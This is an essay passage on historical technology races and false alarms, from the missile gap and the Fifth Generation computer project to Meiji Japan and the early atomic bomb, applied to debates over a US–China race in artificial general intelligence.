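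The panel wanted the United States to plan for 600 ICBMs in its first force instead of 80. It also proposed dispersing the bombers, keeping them on alert and building fallout shelters across the country. The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for civil defence. The panel did little to establish Soviet intentions. It found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" that Soviet aims were expansionist, which left the burden of proof on anybody who doubted the threat.

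The main points soon reached the newspapers, and Eisenhower's opponents took them up. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, predicted that the most dangerous years of the missile gap would be 1960 to 1964. He feared that a Soviet first strike could make it hard for the United States to use its ability to destroy the Soviet Union, though he did not claim that it would lose that ability. In his presidential campaign two years later, he attacked the Republicans over the gap.

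### What the satellites found

From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from about 80,000 feet. They found the test ranges but missed most of the sites where missiles might be deployed. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for diplomatic reasons for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. That August, the first fully successful satellite in a secret programme called Corona brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird.

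American agencies had still not identified a single operational Soviet launch site, but they produced three forecasts for mid-1963. An editorial footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* gives the figures: the Army and Navy preferred a forecast of 200 launchers, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing their best evidence as insufficient. Analysts had looked for missile sites and found none, and he argued that disregarding this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

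More photographs arrived over the following year, and the estimates of Soviet strength in 1961 fell.

| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Army and Navy: about 50 missiles |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | State Department: 75–125, possibly 200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force: about 50 |

After the last of these, dated 21 September 1961, only the Air Force still believed in a missile gap. Its declassified text is in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The analysts thought the Soviets had few ICBMs because their leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first model, which worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and wait for a smaller, better one.

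Belfield and Ruhl use Ellsberg's count of four Soviet missiles to about forty American ones. Ellsberg attributed the count to the 1961 estimate and placed all four Soviet missiles at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Neither the June nor the September range goes as low as four, but the September estimate included the possibility that the true force was just a few launchers at the test range and perhaps Plesetsk.

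Ellsberg's number is much closer to what the Soviet Union had built. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* lists four launch sites at Plesetsk, and RussianSpaceWeb dates two of them only to July 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *R-7* lists six launch facilities, including those at the test range. So Ellsberg was roughly right about the missiles but not about the official estimate. With 25 Soviet launchers, the American advantage would have been less than two to one rather than ten to one.

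On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the new assessment public in a speech to businessmen in Virginia. He said, in excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had told reporters so at the time, which embarrassed a White House that had just won an election on the issue.

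The build-up continued anyway. In the same speech Gilpatric promised faster delivery of Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, and more production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Belfield counts Gilpatric's speech among the harms of the affair. He follows Ellsberg in suggesting that it humiliated Khrushchev, provoked the largest nuclear test in history nine days later and helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. At least the second claim is wrong, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech.

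### Why the error lasted four years

The Soviet government encouraged the belief that it was building missiles in large numbers. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper repeated this as fact. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, finally reported that senior generals considered such claims a bluff. Meanwhile Soviet officials moved missile equipment at night and kept even routine place names secret. The CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, describes a system of false postal addresses that hid where missile troops were stationed. A weak state can deter an attack by pretending to be strong, but it may also frighten its rival into arming, as Khrushchev did.

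The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and therefore a reason to buy more missiles and bombers of its own. Intelligence officers at SAC made the most extreme claims. Kaplan describes their briefings on ICBMs supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. No photograph could refute these claims, because the officers took an empty field as evidence that the Soviets had hidden their missiles well. The Army and Navy gave much lower estimates, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so few people in the CIA or the Air Force took those estimates seriously.

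The analysts at RAND did not know that the agencies disagreed, because after 1958 they received estimates only from the Air Force. They knew that forecasts could be wrong, so they checked their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. This seemed cautious to them, but some agencies were predicting only 50.

The lack of photographs made all this harder to settle. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, went with Senator Stuart Symington to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles told them that the Soviet Union had tested six ICBMs. Lanphier replied that a missile needed about twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country about to deploy 100 must have fired more than six, and the CIA must have missed some tests. His reasoning was sound, but over the following months Dulles and his staff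 came to accept the other explanation, that the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong.

Eisenhower was sceptical of the missile gap from early on. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him wary. But he could not explain his doubts without revealing the U-2, so his critics thought him complacent. Congress and the press therefore believed in the missile gap more firmly than he did, although he had seen better evidence.

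### Was it unreasonable to act?

A false alarm may still be worth acting on. Suppose that the rival is really racing with probability *p*. A sprint costs *C* in any case, and prevents a loss *L* if the race is real. The sprint is worthwhile if

*pL* > *C*.

If the damage from losing a race would be twenty times the cost of sprinting, a government should sprint whenever it thinks the chance of a real race is above 5 percent. Most of its sprints will then turn out to be unnecessary, but it will have had good reasons for them. The State Department's intelligence chief made a similar argument in his dissent from the June 1961 estimate. He thought that 200 Soviet launchers were much less likely than 100, but the evidence could not rule out 200, and he argued that policymakers needed to know the worst case. Belfield and Ruhl accept this reasoning for the atomic bomb. They write that the American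 scientists were "surely right" to sprint, given what was known in 1942.

The formula's weakness is that it treats *C* as a fixed cost, although a sprint may also start the race it was meant to win. In the 1960s American forecasters made the opposite of the 1957 mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. If the American build-up of the early 1960s was one reason for that effort, *C* should include the cost of the real arms race that followed a few years later. But nobody can say how large the Soviet force would have been without the American build-up.

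The formula also leaves out the option of gathering intelligence before acting. The Corona satellites cost far less than the programme the Gaither panel wanted, and within about a year of their first success in August 1960 they had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Waiting for them would have been a gamble in 1958, because nobody knew when they would work, but much less of one after that first success.

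Another reply is that the alarm helped to prevent the danger. SAC's bombers were vulnerable in 1957, and warnings from RAND and the Gaither panel led the Air Force to disperse them and keep some in the air. By 1963 the United States also had submarines that an enemy could not find and Minuteman missiles in hardened silos. When the Soviet Union deployed its better missile, it could no longer hope to disarm the United States with a surprise attack.

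This is a good defence of part of the American response. Alert bombers and hidden submarines make sense whether the enemy has 10 missiles or 500. It is a weaker defence of the large increase in ICBMs, which the panel justified as a way to match the expected Soviet force. If the analysts of 1961 were right that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to keep their force small because their first missile was a poor weapon, then the alarm did not keep it small.

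Belfield and Ruhl also overstate how far the Soviet Union was from taking part in a missile race. Americans were wrong about who was ahead, but they were right that there was a race. The Soviet Union was developing new ICBMs, and it already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. In September 1961, the analysts forecast that it would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and a later estimate in the State Department archives put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

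The American ICBM programme began before the missile gap. Eisenhower gave the Atlas top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Belfield thinks the sprint brought ICBMs forward by perhaps five years, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1955 date. The sprint probably affected how many ICBMs the United States built more than when it built the first.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

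The Soviet Union made a mistake of its own about biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. The United States kept its promise, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history.

Soviet officials found it hard to believe that a rival would give up a whole class of weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick to better hide the American work. The convention provided for no inspections that could have proved them wrong. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff later argued that the United States had made things worse by using double agents to pass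 the Soviets false reports of a secret weapons programme, in the hope that they would waste money copying it.

The United States did have one real lead. Soviet biology had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. By the early 1970s Western laboratories were well ahead in the techniques that led to genetic engineering. Soviet scientists who wanted money to catch up could tell the leadership that the new biology had military uses. This scientific lead made the imaginary American lead in weapons more believable.

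The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Alibek put its spending in 1990 at close to a billion dollars. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union gained no usable advantage, since it could not deter anybody with weapons it denied having. The mistaken belief that the Americans were still developing such weapons only partly explains why the programme continued. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and by the 1970s many scientists and officers depended on the work for their careers. Some of them would probably have found reasons to continue even with proof that the Americans had stopped.

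### The Fifth Generation computer

Japan caused a different kind of alarm in October 1981, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry described a ten-year computer project to foreign experts in Tokyo. The ministry wanted a "fifth generation" of machines that could understand speech, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. Work began in 1982 at a new institute, with researchers on loan from eight companies. The researchers chose logic programming, in which people give the computer facts and rules and it works out what follows. To make this fast enough, they designed special machines with many processors working at once.

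Foreigners had reason to worry, because Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips and the ministry had a reputation for picking winners. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. That year the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade on projects that included a driverless military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Britain began the five-year Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid about £200 million and industry paid the rest.

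The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on the project. Its institute built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy special ones. The project never came close to its goals in speech and translation. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

The responses did not reach their main goals either. DARPA dropped the driverless vehicle before the end of the 1980s, though its money advanced parallel computing and speech recognition. British universities and companies learned to work together through Alvey, but the programme did not save the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the eight companies behind the Japanese project, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

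Japan really was competing in this case. The foreign experts were wrong about where the project would lead because they shared the Japanese researchers' belief that machines reasoning from rules were the future of computing, so better intelligence about Japan would not have corrected them. The alarm also helped DARPA officials, who already wanted a large computing programme, sell it to Congress. Since the research had some value, the false alarm probably cost the United States much less than the missile gap did.

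### Establishing that there is a race

Belfield worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He fears that researchers who care about safety will become convinced that a reckless rival has a real chance of building it first. They would then call for a national sprint, as the atomic scientists did, and speed up a technology that nobody yet knows how to control. The rival, most likely China, may not be sprinting. He also thinks his own field feels like RAND did, and that both have had young people who saw no point in saving for a pension.

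He therefore wants strong evidence that a rival is sprinting before anyone calls for a sprint in response. Governments could monitor whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are and who is using them, and what other governments spend. He thinks experts should be wary when officials cite secret evidence, because secrecy shielded the belief in a missile gap from people who could have corrected it, and should remember that a sprint cannot succeed without their help.

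This advice is hard to follow. Belfield and Ruhl themselves cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so draw its rivals into chasing abilities that nobody has. Rivals also cannot check an algorithm by satellite, as they could count launch pads.

Belfield and Ruhl also treat evidence about who is ahead as evidence about who is racing. To calm fears of an "AI gap" with China, they noted in 2022 that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips and the most influential research, and that more than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there after graduating. All of that could be true even if China was trying hard to catch up. Determining whether a race exists requires evidence of what the other side is trying to do. American analysts badly misjudged this about the Soviet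 Union even when they had the factory's serial numbers.

Belfield defined a national sprint as spending about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. For the United States in 2022, that was about $84 billion. American technology companies now spend several times as much each year on data centres, and they are competing with each other as well as with China. Proof that China was not racing would therefore remove only one of their reasons for hurrying.

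## The view that recognition is seldom what decides

There are two reasons to doubt that a government's beliefs about its rival have a large effect on the outcome of a race, although people who worry about missed races and people who worry about imaginary ones both assume they do. Some states have watched a rival pull ahead and been unable to do much about it. And some technologies, such as electricity, spread so slowly and widely that nobody can say who won.

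Under the timing condition, *L* + *R* < *D*, a state that responds too slowly loses even if it recognises the lead immediately, and a state that faces no decision point can recognise the lead late and still have time to respond. The recognition lag changes the result only when a state can respond in time but has little time to spare. Britain's naval race with Germany was such a case, since Britain had perhaps two years to spare. Those who play down recognition think such cases are rare.

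### Made in Germany

In 1870 Britain was the world's largest manufacturer. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 percent in 1880 to 18.5 percent in 1900, while Germany's grew by more than half. By 1913 the United States produced more per person than Britain, and German industrial workers were more productive than British ones.

Many people in Britain saw this coming. In 1867 the chemist Lyon Playfair, back from serving as a juror at the Paris Exhibition, warned that other countries were overtaking Britain because they trained their engineers and managers better. A royal commission spent the early 1880s touring technical schools on the Continent. In 1887 Parliament passed a law to stop foreign manufacturers from passing off their goods as British, and shoppers discovered from the marks of origin that many goods now carried how much of what they bought was German. In 1896 the journalist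 Ernest Williams took the title of his best-seller, *Made in Germany*, from the mark. He told readers to look for it all over their houses, from the piano in the drawing room to the mug on the kitchen dresser.

Ministers were worried too, but they could not agree on how to measure the problem. In *The Weary Titan*, a study of British officials between 1895 and 1905, Friedberg argues that they were slow to recognise the country's decline partly because they relied on simple indicators that often misled them. Joseph Chamberlain, the most powerful minister to take up the issue, relied on exports. In October 1903, just after resigning to campaign for tariffs, he said in Glasgow that exports had grown by only about 7.5 percent since 1872, while the population had grown by 30 percent. His opponents replied that 1872 had been a boom year when prices were very high. Prices had fallen far since then,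 so the quantity of goods Britain exported had grown much faster than their value. Both sides' figures were correct. The prime minister, Arthur Balfour, never managed to set up a royal commission to settle the matter, and in 1906 the voters rejected tariffs.

Since 1889 the Admiralty's rule had been to match the battleships of the next two largest navies combined. The rule was easy to apply as long as those navies belonged to France and Russia, but it did not help the Admiralty decide whether to count the United States, which Britain could not hope to outbuild and did not expect to fight.

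Friedberg's work is hard to cite in support of the view that recognition seldom matters. He thinks Britain's rulers failed both to understand the early evidence of decline and to respond to it. He also criticises theories in which a shift in power leads directly to a change in policy, because a government that does not know it is falling behind has no reason to look for allies.

Friedberg's critics doubt that the officials were slow. A review essay, *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), objects that case studies like his cannot establish that they were, because weak evidence should change a sensible person's mind only a little, and nobody can work out from the archives exactly how much the evidence of 1900 should have moved a minister. Neilson (1991), in *'Greatly Exaggerated'*, goes further and calls Britain's decline before 1914 a myth. If the decline was small or doubtful,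 the officials who argued about it were behaving reasonably.

It is also unclear what Britain would have done differently if they had all agreed. The United States had nearly twice Britain's population in 1900 and a continent's worth of coal, iron and farmland, which no tariff could have changed. Britain did offset some of its relative weakness through diplomacy. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and avoided a quarrel with the United States, which let it bring ships home to face Germany. This was a good response for a government that supposedly had not understood its position.

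Technical education is the hardest part of the story to excuse, because Britain could have trained many more engineers and had known about the problem since Playfair's warning in 1867. Parliament did not let local councils pay for technical classes until 1889. Britain failed to act on a widely known problem, so recognising it earlier would probably not have helped much.

### Marshal Ogarkov's revolution

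The Soviet Union in its last years is a better example of a state that saw what was coming and could not respond. It planned to fight a war in Europe by attacking in successive waves, or echelons. Most of its forces would stay well back and spread out to protect them from nuclear weapons. They would mass only at the front, too close to NATO's troops for NATO to use nuclear weapons safely. In the mid-1970s American planners began looking for a way to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. New microprocessors and sensors made it possible to hit moving tanks far behind the front with guided weapons. In 1978 DARPA combined several projects to do this under the name Assault Breaker.

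The political scientist Dima Adamsky describes the Soviet reaction in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a chapter of his book on military innovation. Soviet military theorists had been working on the question since the mid-1970s, before NATO settled on its new doctrine. They thought that tanks and aircraft had completely changed war in the twentieth century, that nuclear missiles had then done so again, and that computers, sensors and precision weapons were about to change it a third time. Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, promoted officers who had written about this idea and argued for it himself in books and articles.

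Their central idea was the "reconnaissance-strike complex". Satellites, aircraft and ground sensors would find a target, an automated command system would choose a weapon, and a long-range missile would hit the target before it could move. The theorists expected the change to come from linking these parts, none of which was revolutionary alone, because linking them would greatly shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. They concluded that ordinary explosives could then serve many of the purposes of tactical nuclear weapons, and that a major war might stay non-nuclear throughout.

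From 1980, Ogarkov tested these ideas in large exercises. The Zapad-83 manoeuvres trained troops for a war in which both sides had precision weapons. One of his associates, General Danilevich, drafted five classified volumes on how to fight such a war. Soviet writers credited the Americans with inventing the reconnaissance-strike complex, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term, but American specialists who read the Soviet literature thought the idea was purely Soviet.

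The Soviet Union never built the system on any scale. In the mid-1980s Ogarkov himself wrote that there were too few of the new weapons to reorganise the army around them. The Soviet army then fighting in Afghanistan had sensors, command posts and firepower but could link them only in a few small operations. The CIA tracked Soviet efforts to get Western microelectronics, legally and by theft. Those efforts did not close the gap, because an army that wants thousands of guided weapons needs factories that can make the chips reliably. Leslie Gelb of the *New York Times*, who met Ogarkov in Moscow in the early 1980s, later recalled him saying that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and that he was not sure it could have one without a political revolution. Gelb published this only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so he may have remembered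 the remark as sharper than it was, but it fits what Ogarkov was writing at the time.

One can argue, however, that the Soviet Union did fail to recognise the lead, because the leaders who directed the state's resources did not recognise it. Ogarkov commanded soldiers but did not control those resources. He was on very bad terms with his minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and Adamsky writes that the Kremlin, the foreign ministry and the KGB gave his reforms no support. He lost his post in September 1984. Adamsky also thinks that before Gorbachev took power in 1985 the leadership could still have redirected industry by decree but did not want to.

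Probably both were true. A convinced Politburo could have given Ogarkov more money and more of the country's best engineers, but it could not have quickly built a computer industry to match the American one, which depended largely on civilian customers the Soviet Union did not have.

### The Americans, who had the weapons

In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky argues that the United States had the technology but took about a decade to grasp what the Soviet Union had already worked out about it, even though it had plenty of information. The CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974 and by the early 1980s had correctly described the parts of the reconnaissance-strike complex. Yet American intelligence predicted that the new technology would bring only gradual improvements and would not revolutionise war. Senior defence officials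 drew a simpler conclusion from the Soviet writings, that if these weapons worried Moscow, the United States should buy more of them.

A few people disagreed, among them the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In the late 1980s a government commission that Wohlstetter co-chaired concluded that the Soviets understood the implications of American weapons better than the Pentagon did. According to DefenceTalk's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, it was 1992 when Marshall's office began circulating a study of whether the Soviet theorists were right. By then the United States had used many of the weapons against Iraq, and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

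The historian Azar Gat thinks this account is unfair to the Americans, because they and their NATO allies were writing doctrines for the new weapons in the 1970s, at the same time as the Soviet theorists. Adamsky accepts the dates but replies that American officers saw the weapons as a way to do the same job better and did not ask whether they called for a different kind of army. According to a *Book review/Compte rendu* of Adamsky's work, Israel was the first to combine Soviet principles with American technology, in Lebanon in 1982.

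So the army with the better weapons lost little by understanding them late, and its rival gained little from having the better theory. This is good evidence that capacity can matter more than insight, but weaker evidence about recognising a rival's lead, because the Americans were ahead and knew it. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said in 1978 that precision weapons could revolutionise warfare and that the United States should exploit its lead in them. Being as slow as the Pentagon was would be more dangerous for a state that is behind.

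### Ding's argument about diffusion

In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Jeffrey Ding (2021) asked how technological revolutions make some great powers richer than others. The standard answer in his field is the leading-sector account, in which a country that dominates invention in a fast-growing new industry earns monopoly profits from the rest of the world and becomes the leading economy. Those profits shrink as other countries learn to make the product, so it matters a great deal who is first. On this account, Britain rose through cotton textiles, and Germany caught up with it partly through chemicals.

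Ding thinks this describes the wrong technologies. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, are the ones that change whole economies. They keep improving for a long time, almost every industry can use them, and they become much more useful as people invent other things to go with them. Because they depend on these later inventions, they take effect slowly. The first factories to adopt electricity often just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was, so they gained little. Factories became much more productive once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the building to suit the work. In the United States, this improvement came about forty years after the first power stations.

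A country needs thousands of ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, to adapt the technology to a brewery or a shoe factory. It also needs ways for them to share what they learn, such as technical societies and common standards. Ding therefore expects the country that trains such engineers in large numbers to gain the most, even if the breakthrough was made elsewhere.

Ding can test the two accounts because they make different predictions. If the leading-sector account is right, the gains should come soon after the breakthrough, go to the country that dominates invention, and come mostly from a few new industries. If Ding is right, the gains should take decades, go to the country that adopts most widely, and show up across the economy.

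His first case is Britain's industrial revolution. In the 1780s Henry Cort found a cheap way to make wrought iron. Iron goods were only a small share of British exports, so they did not earn large monopoly profits. Ding finds that iron's main effect on growth came only after about 1815, once British mechanics had learned to make precise machines from it and other industries had begun to use them. The delay also fits what happened to China in 1841, when the British had been learning to work with cheap iron for half a century before they built the iron steamer that destroyed the Chinese junks.

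The second case is the American rise before the First World War. Britain, France and Germany were all stronger in science and also built very sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used such tools in far more industries to make interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to how countries trained engineers, in Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanical arts", and many of these set up engineering courses. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them mainly theory and did not connect them well to industry.

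Japan is the most useful case, because it should have overtaken the United States if the leading-sector account were right. From 1960 to 1990 Japan's output in the leading sectors grew faster than America's, and by the 1980s Japan dominated the markets for important products such as memory chips. But in the 1990s its productivity and income per person stopped catching up with American levels, and the gap between the two countries in the use of computers widened. Ding argues that American universities had trained a much broader pool of people who could use computers in other industries.

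Ding draws on new data about when each country adopted each technology, which earlier writers on the rise of great powers did not have. But he has only three cases, and each has other explanations. Japan's share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s and left its banks with many bad loans, which would have slowed its growth however many programmers it had. The general-purpose technology is also easier to identify afterwards. For the first industrial revolution, he considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates, and someone living in 1790 could not have known which to watch.

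Ding has since applied the argument to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, as an example of how misleading it is to judge a country by its inventions. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but it was bad at spreading new technology through its economy. Ogarkov faced much the same problem thirty years later. Ding and Allan Dafoe have also argued that electricity changed armed forces slowly and in many small ways, and that it helped most where the electrical industry was strong.

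If a lead takes decades to affect the balance of power, a government that notices it five or ten years late has not lost much. Ding said in 2022 that AI might take four decades to show up in national productivity. His estimate depends on AI spreading as earlier technologies did, and AI that could do the adapting itself might not. The American case is even stronger evidence against the idea that recognition decides a race. Congress passed the Morrill Act during the Civil War to educate farmers and mechanics, not to win a race with Britain or Germany, yet the act helped the United States overtake both.

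Under Ding's argument, a government still needs to recognise when a rival is expanding its engineering education, which is harder to see than an invention. Sputnik drew wide attention, but a rival's hundredth engineering college draws little, and a government watching for breakthroughs can miss the expansion for a generation.

### Electricity had no winner

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI with earlier technologies that gave the first developers no lasting dominance. Edison got rich from electricity, but all developed countries now have it. Benz and Ford made cars first, and Toyota later did just as well. Computers followed the same pattern. Alexander argues that a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, much as a country behind in stealth technology has slightly less stealthy bombers, and that it can usually catch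 up by stealing the technology.

Alexander makes one exception for nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or does not, and another for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But he thinks that anyone who believes in a fast takeoff should be far more worried about losing control of the AI than about China. He is criticising people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers, and then call it a race they must win when someone proposes to slow down.

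Alexander is right that these two positions conflict, but his history is less convincing. To say that all developed countries have electricity is nearly circular, since having it is a large part of being developed. He also says that electricity, cars and computers did not change the balance of power, whereas Ding thinks it shifted a great deal in the same period, towards the countries that adopted such technologies most widely. And the Soviet Union spent years stealing microelectronics without catching up. Alexander shows that the inventor's country has no lasting advantage, but not that every country can safely be late.

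Dan Wang's view in his *2025 letter* is closer to Ding's. Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that either country can use AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He thinks Chinese AI companies are behind American ones, but not by years. If an American company built a superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow soon after, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, so the American advantage would not last unless it was decisive at once.

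Wang therefore sees no race "with a clear end point" and would rather ask which country will make better use of AI over the long run. That depends partly on electricity supply. China's generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that good models are becoming cheap and common and that the advantage will go to whoever deploys them best.

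### Two replies

Wang's example of the bomb can also be used against his argument. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends Wang's essay in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* but points out that the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had got the bomb first. During the Cold War it mattered less who had been second or third. The same technology can therefore have a decision point in one period and none in another, depending on whether the rivals are fighting for survival when it arrives. Roggeveen thinks the answer for AI depends on whether the United States and China are in such a fight, and on how powerful AI becomes.

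This seriously limits Ding's argument, which is about economic growth over decades. A government cannot wait for diffusion if its rival may use a new weapon next year. But nuclear weapons are unusual. The precision weapons of the 1970s, which Soviet marshals compared with them, took about fifteen years to go from the first projects to use in a major war.

The other reply is that a government that recognises a lead early enough can rebuild the country to increase its capacity to respond, as Japan did after 1868. The men who overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate no longer had to balance the regional lords against each other. They abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a national land tax within the next two years. Also in 1871, about half the government's leaders left on a tour of the United States and Europe, lasting nearly two years, to learn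 how these countries worked. An engineering college with a Scottish principal opened in Tokyo in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, using British-built battleships against Russia.

In the timing condition, *R* then depends partly on politics. Japan took 27 years from the change of government to its victory over China, a long response time, but it started early enough. The Qing government was also buying modern weapons by the 1860s, yet it lost to Japan despite having them. Both governments knew that the West was ahead, but they differed in what they were willing to change at home. Meiji Japan shows that recognition can start a successful response, and the comparison with the Qing shows that recognition is not enough. Ogarkov, if Gelb remembered him correctly, understood that the Soviet Union needed a similar change, but the state did not survive Gorbachev's attempt at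 one.

### A state that had everything except the knowledge

The best evidence against this view would be a state that had the factories, engineers and money to match a rival, did not know it needed to, and suffered a lasting loss before it found out. The state would also need to have caught up quickly once it knew, to prove that it had lacked nothing else.

None of the cases so far quite shows a state that had the capacity to compete but lost through poor understanding or inattention. The Pentagon of the 1980s had ample capacity and understood its own weapons poorly, but it was ahead, and no rival was able to take advantage. Britain before 1909 had fast shipyards and an inattentive government, but it recognised the race in time.

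The British dye industry comes closer to being a case where earlier recognition could have changed the outcome. William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, and Britain had plenty of coal tar to make dyes from and the world's largest textile industry to buy them. German companies took over the trade anyway. When war broke out in 1914, Britain was importing most of its dyes from Germany, including those for its soldiers' uniforms. The government then backed a new dye company, and by the mid-1920s British firms were supplying most of the home market, so Britain could probably have made its own dyes all along. But British manufacturers had known for decades that most of their dyes came from Germany and had not thought it mattered, and the shortage did not cost Britain the war.

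Such cases may be rare even if recognition matters, because a country with good engineers and plenty of money usually also has people who read foreign journals and visit foreign factories, so it tends to learn of a rival's progress early. When a country has both recognition and capacity, it is hard to tell from the record which of them decided the outcome. A capable state is most likely to lack recognition when its rival hides what it is doing, and it cannot respond to a lead it cannot see.

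## Whether secrecy hides a lead: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union all studied the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, and each had to guess how far the others had got. British and American leaders feared that Germany was ahead, but it never came close to a bomb. German physicists also thought they were ahead, although the Americans had passed them by the end of 1942. Stalin's spies reported the British plans in 1941, but he made the bomb a top priority only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima.

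The science behind the atomic bomb was public. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, which they called fission. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists everywhere could see that such a reaction might make an explosive. But only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons. A country that wanted a bomb had to separate the two, which are chemically the same, or build a reactor to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

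### The fear of a German bomb

In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, told the military authorities in Berlin that the first country to use fission would have an "unsurpassable advantage", according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. By September the German army had a research programme and had recruited Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist still in the country.

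Physicists who had fled Hitler expected Germany to be interested in uranium. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian in New York, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible. As evidence of German interest, the letter said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young physicist at a Berlin institute studying uranium, was the son of a senior foreign ministry official. This evidence was weak, but Szilárd was right that the Germans were interested.

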